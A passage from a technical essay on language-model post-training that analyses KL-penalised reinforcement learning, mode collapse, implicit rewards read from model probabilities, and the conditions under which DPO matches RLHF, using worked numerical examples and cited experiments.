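| Comparisons, through a reward model r̂ and a KL penalty | π₀(y\|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x) | Reverse |
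| Program's reward with a KL penalty | π₀(y\|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) | Reverse |
| Any reward without a penalty | Any distribution over the top-scoring outputs | None |

The idea predates today's language models. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) criticises cross-entropy for treating all incorrect answers as equally wrong, however close they are to the reference answer. It instead samples training answers with probability proportional to the exponential of a reward, such as similarity to the reference answer, and trains on them by maximum likelihood. The paper shows that this method and entropy-regularised reward maximisation minimise the KL divergence between the same two distributions, but in opposite directions. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states the two corresponding results for current practice, where the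 target distribution includes a reference policy.

The proof that cross-entropy is not the expected value of a fixed reward does not apply to rewards with a KL penalty, because one can then choose a reward whose target is any distribution with the same support as the reference policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this for a mixture of two bell curves.

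Minimizing the forward or the reverse KL divergence to the same target leads to the same optimum if the model can represent that target, since both divergences are then zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a target that has two peaks. A single bell curve spreads over both peaks under the forward divergence but settles on one under the reverse. A model with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome recovers both peaks under either divergence. So "mode seeking" describes what the reverse divergence does to a model that cannot fit the target, and how far it applies to language models depends on what they can represent and which solution training reaches.

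### Binary rewards as the penalty shrinks

With correct-or-not rewards, the target approaches the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer as β approaches 0. In the prime-number example, the target probability of "27" drops from 0.17 at β = 0.5 to 0.01 at β = 0.2 and below 0.0001 at β = 0.1, while the ratio of "29" to "31" stays at 3. The limit is therefore (0, 0.75, 0.25). Dymetman calls this limiting distribution the filtered model, written p* below.

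Of all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, the filtered model is the closest to the reference policy. If q is any such distribution and s is the reference policy's pass rate, then π₀(y|x) = s p*(y|x) for every correct answer, and so

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖p*) − log s

The last term is fixed, and the first is zero only if q = p*. In the example, the minimum loss is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92.

A small penalty thus breaks the tie between the distributions over correct answers. For any β above zero, the filtered model scores higher than all the others, by a margin that shrinks as β does.

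Training a language model to minimize the reverse divergence from the filtered model p* directly would not work, because that divergence is infinite for any policy that might answer "27". A standard language model always might, since it gives every token some probability. The divergence is infinite whether the model answers "27" once in a million times or every time. It is also infinite for the target p_β at every β > 0, even though the probability p_β gives each answer converges to its probability under p* as β approaches 0. The forward divergence KL(p*‖p_β) is finite and falls from 0.185 at β = 0.5 to 0.010 at β = 0.2.

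Developers who use the reverse divergence therefore have to make β small to approach the filtered model. At small β, however, a policy very different from the filtered model can score higher on the objective than one that resembles it. Dymetman constructs a case with five outputs, of which the first three are correct. The reference policy is (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). He compares two candidate policies by their total variation distance from the filtered model, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

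| Candidate | Pass rate | Distance from filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The first candidate is the filtered model with a few errors mixed in. The second gives nearly the same answer every time. Moving from the first to the second raises the pass rate by 0.05 and the divergence from the reference policy by 0.78, so J changes by 0.05 − 0.78β. The second candidate therefore has the higher J when β is below 0.064. Neither is the best possible policy, and maximizing J would produce neither if the model could represent the target. If it cannot, the available options may be policies like these two.

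### Why a language model may miss the filtered distribution

It may seem odd that a language model could fail to represent the filtered version of itself. The difficulty appears when one writes the filtered model token by token. Let V be the reference policy's chance of ending with a correct answer after a given piece of text. The filtered model gives the next token the probability

π₀(token | text so far) × V(text with token) / V(text so far)

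For the first digit 2, this is 0.9 × (1/3)/0.4 = 0.75. To reproduce the filtered model, a network therefore has to compute, at every token, the probability of succeeding from there. This is easy for a two-digit answer, but in the middle of a long proof it can be as hard as finding the rest of the proof. Dymetman points out that memorising one correct proof is much easier, since the network only needs to make each token of that proof probable in turn.

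He tests the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens from the set 0, 1, 2, and a sequence is correct if its last token equals its first. The reference policy, which conditions on all the earlier tokens, produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy being trained chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it has no access to the first token, which it has to match.

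| β | Entropy | Most probable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained policy stops producing those six. At small β, the trained policy's distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, though a policy of the same restricted type can get within 0.37.

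The forward divergence also works poorly for this model. Its optimum gives every correct sequence some probability but is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. With the same target, the reverse divergence gives a model that is almost always right but always repeats itself.

Dymetman also removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent at small β still collapsed. The early gradient towards a higher pass rate moved the policy to a narrow solution before it got close to the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided the problem. He presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction. This result suggests that a more capable network would not fully prevent the collapse.

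(Settling on part of a target is not always harmful. Lambert argues that the reverse divergence lets a model learn a new task while leaving older knowledge alone, whereas the forward divergence pulls probability away from it. The targets may deserve some of the credit. Fine-tuning aims at the new examples alone, while the target of a penalised reward includes the reference policy as a factor.)

### Evidence from theorem proving

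Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a paper that Dymetman co-wrote, aim at the filtered model directly and vary the divergence. They use a family of divergences with a parameter α, which approaches the forward KL divergence as α goes to 0 and the reverse as α goes to 1. Training is a policy gradient in which each sampled answer gets the weight

(p*(y|x)/π(y|x))^(1−α) − 1

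up to a constant factor. The filtered model's normalising constant is the reference policy's pass rate, which they estimate from the answers sampled in training. Suppose the policy in the prime-number example has drifted to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so that "31" has become too rare.

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "27" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "29" | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.0002 |
| "31" | 4 | 1.24 | 0.0016 |

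At α = 0 the weight strongly favours the neglected answer. Near α = 1 all correct answers get nearly equal weight, and the update becomes the one a plain correct-or-not reward would give. When α is small, the weights for neglected answers can grow very large, and Kruszewski and colleagues had to cap them at 10 to keep training stable.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, and tested it on 200 others. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled proofs is correct. The model trained with GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that uses the average reward of a group of samples as its baseline, had a much higher pass@1 than the untrained model, but the untrained model had overtaken it by pass@16. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof in all 16 samples. The α method with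 α = 0.25 had the highest pass@256 and still clearly beat the untrained model at pass@1. With α = 0.999, it roughly matched the reinforcement learning methods at pass@1 and usually kept more coverage.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the reverse divergence causes the loss of diversity and that the filtered target is sound. Their experiment supports this only in part. Lower values of α preserved coverage, in one task with one base model. But their standard GRPO runs set β to zero, so those runs had no KL penalty and did not minimise the reverse divergence from any particular target. They also ran GRPO with β = 0.1, where the target is nearly the filtered model for all but very hard problems, because it multiplies the odds of a correct proof by 22,000. This run improved pass@1 without much loss of coverage, although α = 0.25 did better. If the reverse divergence were the main cause,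 this run should also have lost much of its coverage.

Without a KL penalty, the policy gradient can lose diversity because of how it updates the policy, even among answers that earn the same reward. Its average step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. In the prime-number example, where "29" and "31" earn equal reward, the first step moved their probability ratio from 3 to 3.4. With very small steps, the ratio reaches 21 by the time the pass rate is about 99%, and it keeps growing without limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as only a counterweight. Its remedy divides the reward by the policy's probability of the outcome. If this weight is held constant during differentiation, the average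 update is a cross-entropy step towards a target proportional to the reward, which here gives "29" and "31" a probability of one half each.

### Whether the target is too narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues locate the fault in the target. The normalising constant cancels from the ratio of two target probabilities, which leaves

log [p_β(y|x)/p_β(y′|x)] = log [π₀(y|x)/π₀(y′|x)] + [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]/β

Small differences in reward therefore have enormous effects when β is small. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. If a reward model scored "29" at 1.0 and "31" at 0.9, a perfectly trained model would give "31" a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴ and never output it in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer keeps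 some probability. That is true here as well, but it doesn't ensure that sampling will ever produce a second answer.

When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes, and the target keeps the reference policy's ratio between the two answers at any β. The answer "31" stays three times rarer than "29". GX-Chen and colleagues also count this target as collapsed if the reference policy strongly favours one correct answer. The unchanged ratio explains why such training never promotes a rare correct answer over a common one. But the target cannot explain why a trained model's coverage falls below the reference policy's, because every correct answer is at least as probable under the target as under the reference. For correct-or-not rewards, that drop in coverage must come from what the model can represent or from the path that training takes.

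Their remedy changes the reward. Among the answers that score above a threshold, it picks the one that the reference policy finds most probable, z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(x,z) + β log [π₀(z|x)/π₀(y|x)]

In the example, "31" now earns 1 + 0.5 log 3 = 1.55, and the target becomes 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. For a given z this is still a fixed reward, since π₀ does not change. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this reward improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. However, equal probability for all good outputs is a strange goal for long texts. A proof has a vast number of correct but bizarre variants, and a perfectly trained model would produce those most of the time.

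Reversing the penalty is a different change from reversing the divergence to the target. If the penalty is β KL(π₀‖π), GX-Chen and colleagues show, the optimum is

β π₀(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y))

where the constant Λ exceeds the largest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5 the example gives 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, and "29" is still three times as likely as "31". The gradient is not that of a forward divergence from any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering every mode does not carry over. In a test on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward one kept the model's answers more random than the problems called for.

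## Reading a reward from a model's probabilities

The formula for the target distribution also works in reverse. Take any policy π that gives some probability to exactly the same answers as the reference policy, and let

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the context. With this reward, the target formula returns π, since c(x) cancels. The policy π is therefore optimal for r, which is its implicit reward.

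In the prime-number example with β = 0.5, the target probabilities were 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. With c(x) = 0, the formula gives −0.63 for "27" and 0.37 for each of the primes. The original rewards were 0, 1 and 1, so the formula recovers the gap of 1 between "27" and the primes, but every value is too low by β log Z(x), which is 0.63 here. Z(x) cannot be calculated from the two policies without already knowing the rewards.

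The formula gives an implicit reward for any policy π with the right support, however π was produced. For example, a single cross-entropy step on "29" moved the reference policy's probabilities to 0.322 for "27", 0.590 for "29" and 0.088 for "31". At β = 0.5, the implicit reward of the new policy is −0.31 for "27", 0.34 for "29" and −0.06 for "31". It correctly ranks "31" above "27", but the training example gave no evidence for that ranking. The step lowered the score of "27" more than that of "31" only because the model had given "27" more probability. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned.

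### The soft Bellman equation

A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. To connect these scores with rewards, write s for the text so far, a for the next token, and sa for the text with that token added. Let r(s,a) be a reward for the token, so that an answer's reward is the sum over its tokens. If the goal is to maximise expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, the best policy satisfies

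Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa)

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β)

The sum runs over possible next tokens. V(s) is the soft value of the text s, the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from there on, counting entropy. It is zero once the answer is complete. Q(s,a) is the action value of the token a, its own reward plus the soft value of the text it leads to. The first two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. As β approaches 0, V(s) approaches the largest Q(s,a), and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) points out.

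A KL penalty fits the same scheme. Subtracting β KL(π‖π₀) is the same as adding β times the entropy of π and β times the average of log π₀ under π, so we add β log π₀(a|s) to each token's reward. In the prime-number example, we give the reward of 1 for a correct answer at the last digit.

| Text so far | Next digit | Token reward | Value of what follows | Action value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
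| (none) | 2 | −0.05 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| (none) | 3 | −1.15 | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The calculation starts with the second digits and works back. Multiplying the probabilities along each path reproduces the target. The probability of the digit 3 doubles from 0.1 in the reference policy to 0.2 because a correct answer always follows it. The soft value of the bare prompt is 0.63, which is the β log Z(x) missing from the recovered rewards.

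Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, derived these equations starting from cross-entropy training. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood sets a target for whole answers, and they wanted a target for each token, such that the product of the token targets equals the target for the whole answer. Infinitely many sets of token scores produce such targets, so they also fixed the score of the token that ends the answer. The only scores that meet both conditions solve the soft Bellman equation, where a token's reward is the increase in the answer's reward when that token is added.

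Dai and colleagues then trained a network to estimate the action values. It had access to the reference answer, which makes the estimation much easier than writing the answer. Training a model towards the resulting token targets beat reward-augmented maximum likelihood on two benchmark datasets. (The plan had been to sample training answers from the estimated targets as well, but the samples were not diverse enough.)

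The equations also run from scores to rewards. Given a model's scores, set Q to β times the score and solve the first line for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(sa)

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that this map between token rewards and next-token scores is one-to-one. Computing rewards from scores takes computation proportional to the length of the answer, while computing scores from rewards requires summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

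Blondel and colleagues also show that the lowest cross-entropy a next-token model can reach is the same as for a model that scores whole answers and normalises over all of them. They confirmed this on synthetic languages small enough for exact calculation, where the two kinds of model reached the same loss and had similar loss curves. They conclude that the next-token objective does not cause language models' failures to plan ahead, because its optimum already accounts for the future through V.

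The proof assumes the model can represent any function. As Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, a real network has to compute V from the text so far, the same difficulty Dymetman found with the filtered model. Their bound for imperfect networks is loose. If every score is within ε of the right one, the divergence from the target is at most 2Tε for answers of up to T tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20.

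### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes on examples and, at every step, reads off the implicit reward of the current policy. Taking the logarithm of the target formula gives

−log π(y|x) = [V(x) − r(x,y)]/β − log π₀(y|x), where V(x) = β log Z(x)

The left side is the cross-entropy loss on an example. The last term is fixed, so training raises the example's reward relative to V(x), which increases when the reward of any answer increases. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1, the loss on "29" is (0.63 − 1)/0.5 + 1.20 = 0.47, which is −log 0.62. Fine-tuning therefore estimates a reward, as in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, but with the reference policy included in the likelihood.

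In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues reach this conclusion by a longer route, through the game between a policy and a reward. It relies on several assumptions:

- The aim is to match the demonstrator's distribution over texts and next tokens, with a KL penalty towards the reference policy.
- The policy and the reward can swap the order of their moves without changing the value of the game.
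- The policy is always optimal for the current reward. At the start, the reward is constant for each prompt, which makes the reference policy optimal.
- The penalty on the reward is linear.
- The value of the text after the last token is constant.
- The scores may differ from the action values by a constant for each text, but these constants vary less between texts than the values do.

The third assumption adds no restriction, since every policy is optimal for its implicit reward. The fourth does not follow from the total variation distance, which Wang and colleagues start from, but the direct derivation above does not use this assumption. The last is needed only for reading values from the scores, and cross-entropy training does not enforce it.

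Wang and colleagues note that log π₀ disappears from the gradient and infer that nothing in fine-tuning limits how far the model drifts. They tried two remedies, a smaller learning rate and replacing the linear penalty with one from another divergence, either Pearson χ² or squared Hellinger. The Pearson loss stops raising an example's probability once the example's implicit reward reaches 2. They fine-tuned two models on chat data, then trained them on preferences with DPO. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers.

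| Fine-tuning method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, after DPO | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Cross-entropy, smaller learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson χ² | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

The smaller learning rate did not help everywhere. When Wang and colleagues used SimPO, a related method, instead of DPO, it lowered Mistral's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 22.6 to 14.9. In any case, these results are weak evidence for the reward interpretation, because anyone who thought that fine-tuning moves models too far would have predicted them without considering rewards.

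In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues examined whether scores behave like values. They split solutions to mathematics problems into steps and ranked the steps by the value computed from each model's scores. The rankings from different models were positively correlated, and for four models fine-tuned from the same base on different quarters of the data, the correlation was close to 1. But the values could be correlated across models without being related to success. A direct test would check whether steps with higher values lead to correct answers more often.

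Wang and colleagues' failed experiment may be their most informative. They alternated four rounds of fine-tuning on examples with four rounds of training on preferences, and the win rate usually dropped after a return to fine-tuning, for example from 12.9% to 8.4% in the last round. They conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. This is surprising if examples and preferences both teach an implicit reward, but two datasets can be evidence about rewards in the same mathematical form and still favour different answers.

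In *UFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) mix the two kinds of data instead. They give every example answer a reward of 1 and train the model so that σ(β log(π/π₀)) approaches that reward, dropping the context term c(x). They argue, in what they call a "non-rigorous proof", that this maximises the probability of the examples, as fine-tuning does. This is true for a single example, but if "29" and "31" are equally common, the optimum at β = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, whereas cross-entropy gives each 0.5.

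Dropping c(x) also restricts which rewards a model can fit. To have implicit rewards of exactly 0, 1 and 1 at β = 0.5, a policy would need probabilities of 0.60, 2.22 and 0.74, which is impossible because they sum to more than 1. In tests on Mistral-7B, training on the mixed data gave an average of 32.8 on six benchmarks, compared with 29.1 for fine-tuning followed by DPO. Most of the gain came from one instruction-following benchmark, where the score rose from 26.6 to 46.0.

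### Using a language model as its own reward model

If ordinary training already produces a reward, a developer might not need preference data at all. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make this argument for any model trained by next-token prediction. They treat the scores as action values and compute token rewards from them, with α as the temperature (the role β has had so far). Added up over an answer, the values in the middle cancel, leaving

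r(x,y) = α log π̂(y|x) + V(x)

where π̂ is the trained model. For answers to the same prompt, this reward amounts to the model's own log-probability. It resembles the reward that Gorbett and Shirazi take from a second model, except that here the policy can start from the very model that supplies it.

In the prime-number example, the reference policy's most probable answer is "27", which is wrong. "27" therefore has the highest reward, and maximising that reward lowers the pass rate from 0.4 to 0. A KL penalty towards the same model doesn't prevent the shift towards "27". With α = 1, the target is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.5, the probabilities are cubed and renormalised, which raises the probability of "27" to 0.89.

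Li and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on this reward has a better error bound than imitation, because the bound on the shortfall from the demonstrator grows with the length of the answer rather than the square of the length. They assume that the demonstrator's probabilities follow the true reward, so that better answers are more common, and that the model's log-probabilities are close to the demonstrator's. Under those conditions, it makes sense to concentrate on probable answers. But a smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the error is smaller, and the bound does not protect against mistakes that are common in the data.

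They tested the reward on RM-Bench, which asks which of two responses is better. Read from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was right 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same model to act as a judge. On the hardest pairs its accuracy was 49.4%, no better than guessing. The developers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also trained it on preferences, so the result does not show how much of this ability comes from next-token prediction. (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards read from probabilities tend to generalise worse than those of a separate reward model.)

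Instructions in the prompt changed the reward considerably. With a prompt for academic preferences, accuracy on academic comparisons was 76.9%, but with a prompt for entertainment it was 30.4%. This is expected of a reward that depends on the context, so the developer's choice of prompt helps define the reward.

In the reinforcement learning test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from the rewards of a frozen copy of itself, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues compare it only with the untrained model, which drifted into nonsense and Python code in the example they print. Making probable text more probable would reduce such errors, so sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature would have been a useful control. They also warn that a model trained this way might reward itself for false or harmful answers that match its learned patterns.

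### Different rewards with the same optimal policy

Even unlimited data cannot fully determine the reward. Li and colleagues concede that the true reward cannot be approximated even with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, so their guarantee covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Three changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The c(x) in the formula for the implicit reward is an added number that depends only on the context. Because of it, a developer cannot use the implicit reward to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

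**Moving reward between tokens.** Potential shaping adds Φ(sa) − Φ(s) to the reward for each token a that follows text s, where Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero for complete answers. Over a whole answer, these additions sum to −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt x. In the example, the original reward assigns the full point to the 1 in "31". The implicit per-token reward, β log(π/π₀), assigns 0.37 to the 3 and nothing to the 1. Both rewards lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy which digit deserves the credit.

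The same freedom exists in a model's scores. If a network adds 5 to the action values of both digits that can follow a 2, its probabilities do not change, but the reward computed for the 2 falls by 5 and the reward for the next digit rises by 5. Cross-entropy is the same for both sets of scores. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds to maximum likelihood a temporal-difference term, which compares a token's action value with the value of the text that follows. Such a term can favour one set of scores over the other, but the preference then comes from the term, not the data.

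**Rescaling.** Doubling both r and β leaves r/β unchanged, so the target stays the same. But the scale matters when someone reuses the reward. Suppose the true β was 0.5 but a developer reads the reward with β = 1. The reward gap between a prime and "27" is then 2 instead of 1. If the developer trains the reference policy on this reward with β = 0.5, the pass rate at the optimum is 0.97 instead of 0.83.

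A reward without a penalty is much harder to recover, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The gaps between rewards are recoverable only because we assume that people or models choose better answers more often, according to a specified formula.

### What the demonstrator is assumed to be doing

When the probabilities come from human examples, using that formula means making an assumption about the people who wrote them. Suppose 70% of the examples are "29" and 30% are "31", and the model fits these frequencies exactly. With β = 0.5, three plausible assumptions about the writers lead to three different conclusions.

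| Assumption about the writers | Reward of "29" minus reward of "31" |
|---|---|
| They choose among all answers in proportion to exp(r/β) | 0.42 |
| They have the reference policy's habits, reweighted by exp(r/β) | −0.13 |
| They always give one of the best answers and break ties arbitrarily | 0 |

The two answers swap order between the first row and the second. The reference policy gives "29" three times as often as "31", but the writers gave it only 2.3 times as often, so they favoured "31" relative to the reference policy. More examples would not help to choose between the rows, because all three assumptions fit the same frequencies.

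Li and colleagues use the first assumption, while the formula with π₀ uses the second. Under the first, splitting an answer across several phrasings lowers the reward of each, which is a problem for long texts. If the writers who meant 29 had split evenly between four phrasings, each would make up 17.5% of the data and have a lower reward than a single standard phrasing of "31". Dividing by π₀ corrects for this if the reference policy spreads its probability over the phrasings in the same way. But it also treats the reference policy's probabilities as neutral, and in this example that policy answers "27" most of the time.

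As with comparisons, none of the three assumptions allows for a shared mistake. If most writers answer "27" because they believe it is prime, that answer gets the highest reward under the first and third assumptions. Under the second, it gets the highest reward only if the writers give it more often, relative to the reference policy, than any other answer.

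## When direct preference training equals reward learning followed by reinforcement learning

Comparisons require less guessing about the writers' intentions, because each one records a choice between two known answers. The usual procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy on that reward with a KL penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy so that the policy's own implicit reward fits the comparisons.

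### The DPO loss

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a comparison is −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). DPO replaces each reward with the implicit one, β log(π/π₀) + c(x). Both answers have the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. This is what makes the method practical, because computing c(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. The loss now depends only on the policy:

L(π) = −E[log σ(Δ)], where Δ = β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

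Each comparison takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference policy, and no sampling. An update moves the parameters along

β σ(−Δ) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

which is a cross-entropy step on the winner minus a cross-entropy step on the loser. The weight σ(−Δ) is the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the opposite choice, so a pair that the policy already gets right by a wide margin hardly counts.

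In the prime-number example, suppose people prefer each prime to "27" in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and split evenly between "29" and "31". With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when "29" is 0.5 × e² = 3.69 times as probable as "27", and "31" is 1.23 times as probable as "27". The probabilities of "27", "29" and "31" are then 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. KL-penalised reinforcement learning had the same target when their rewards were 0, 1 and 1.

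### Conditions for the same optimum

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes agree in general, starting with the case without a reference policy. In this case, direct training uses log π as the reward, and an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage. Suppose the reward model can represent the functions log π that the policies can produce, and no others. Both routes then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training finds. The best policy for this reward with an entropy bonus is π̂, so the reinforcement learning stage returns the same policy as direct training.

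A reference policy complicates this, because DPO's reward is log π − log π₀, and subtracting log π₀ generally changes which functions are available. The theorem for DPO therefore needs an extra assumption, the third in this list:

- Both routes use the same comparisons, the same reference policy and the same β.
- The reward model can represent exactly the functions log π that the policies can produce.
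- The network can represent the policies that are optimal among all possible distributions.
- Every optimisation reaches its global optimum.
- Each optimum is unique. If it isn't, the two routes have the same set of optima but may end at different members of it.

The listed conditions do not require people's preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, direct preference training and reward learning followed by reinforcement learning both fit the same wrong model and make the same error.

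The policy that minimizes the DPO loss may not be unique if the comparisons leave out some answers. Suppose the data compare only "29" with "27". The loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, so a policy that outputs "31" 3% of the time can have the same loss as one that outputs it 99% of the time. The reward model's loss doesn't constrain the score of "31" either, but the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage applies to every answer the policy gives. For the policy to output "31" 99% of the time, the reward model would have to score it about 4 points above "27", when it scores "29" only 1 point above "27".

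Swamy and colleagues present both routes as ways of solving a single problem, which is to minimise

KL(data‖π) + β KL(π‖π₀)

For preferences, the first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The theorems show that the two routes give the same result, but not that either minimises this sum. Suppose the only two answers are "29" and "31", people prefer "29" 70% of the time, and an entropy bonus with β = 1 replaces the second term. Both routes give "29" a probability of 0.70, but the sum is lowest when that probability is about 0.60. They differ because the two-stage method minimises the divergences one after the other instead of minimising their sum.

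Linear SPIN provably has the same average gradient as supervised fine-tuning, even if none of the conditions in the list hold. This result does not extend to SPIN with the DPO loss, because the weight σ(−Δ) then varies between sampled answers. As a result, the extra term for the model's own samples no longer averages to zero after the first update.

### Does the reference policy have to agree with people?

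Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for another condition. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage method.) They claim that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if every comparison in the data satisfies

log [π₀(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] > −[r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)]/β

This condition requires the optimal policy under the KL penalty to give the preferred answer more probability than the rejected one. It can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer and the penalty's weight β is large.

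The prime-number example violates the condition at β = 1, where the left side of the inequality is log(1/6) = −1.79 and the right side is −1. The target probabilities are 0.36 for "27", 0.48 for "29" and 0.16 for "31". People prefer "31" to "27", but the optimal policy gives "27" more than twice the probability of "31", because the reference policy gave it six times the probability and the penalty is strong.

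DPO still reaches the same policy. If "31" wins 73% of its comparisons with "27", the DPO loss on that pair has its minimum, 0.58, at Δ = 1. Raising Δ to 2 would increase the loss to 0.67, because "27" wins the other 27% of comparisons. At Δ = 1 the policy gives "31" and "27" exactly the probabilities in the target. The example is therefore a counterexample to the "only if" in the theorem, at least when the choices vary as Bradley-Terry predicts.

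The proof by Yang and colleagues reaches a different conclusion because its two halves assume different data. The half showing that the methods agree when the condition holds uses preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The half showing that they disagree when it fails assumes the preferred answer wins every time, so a larger Δ always lowers the loss. With such data, the methods would also disagree where the condition holds. For example, "29" against "27" satisfies the condition at β = 1 (−0.69 is greater than −1), but if "29" wins every comparison, DPO drives the probability of "27" towards zero, when it should be 0.36 under the true reward. A reward model trained on the same one-sided data would have the same problem.

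One-sided data are common because most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards then tend towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred answers with almost no probability. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

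The condition is still useful as a warning about the policy that both methods aim for. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with β = 0.1, violated it on 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. A rate close to half is unsurprising, because the rewards shifted the log-ratios by only 0.20 on average, while the reference policy's own log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69. The probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length and phrasing, so a good long answer is often less probable than a bad short one.

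They also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining comparisons. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15.5% and 17.2%, while their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, scored between 24.3% and 27.6%. A bad reference policy therefore hurts DPO, but the result does not test the equivalence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the same policy should also do worse, and the experiment did not include it.

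### The summarisation experiments

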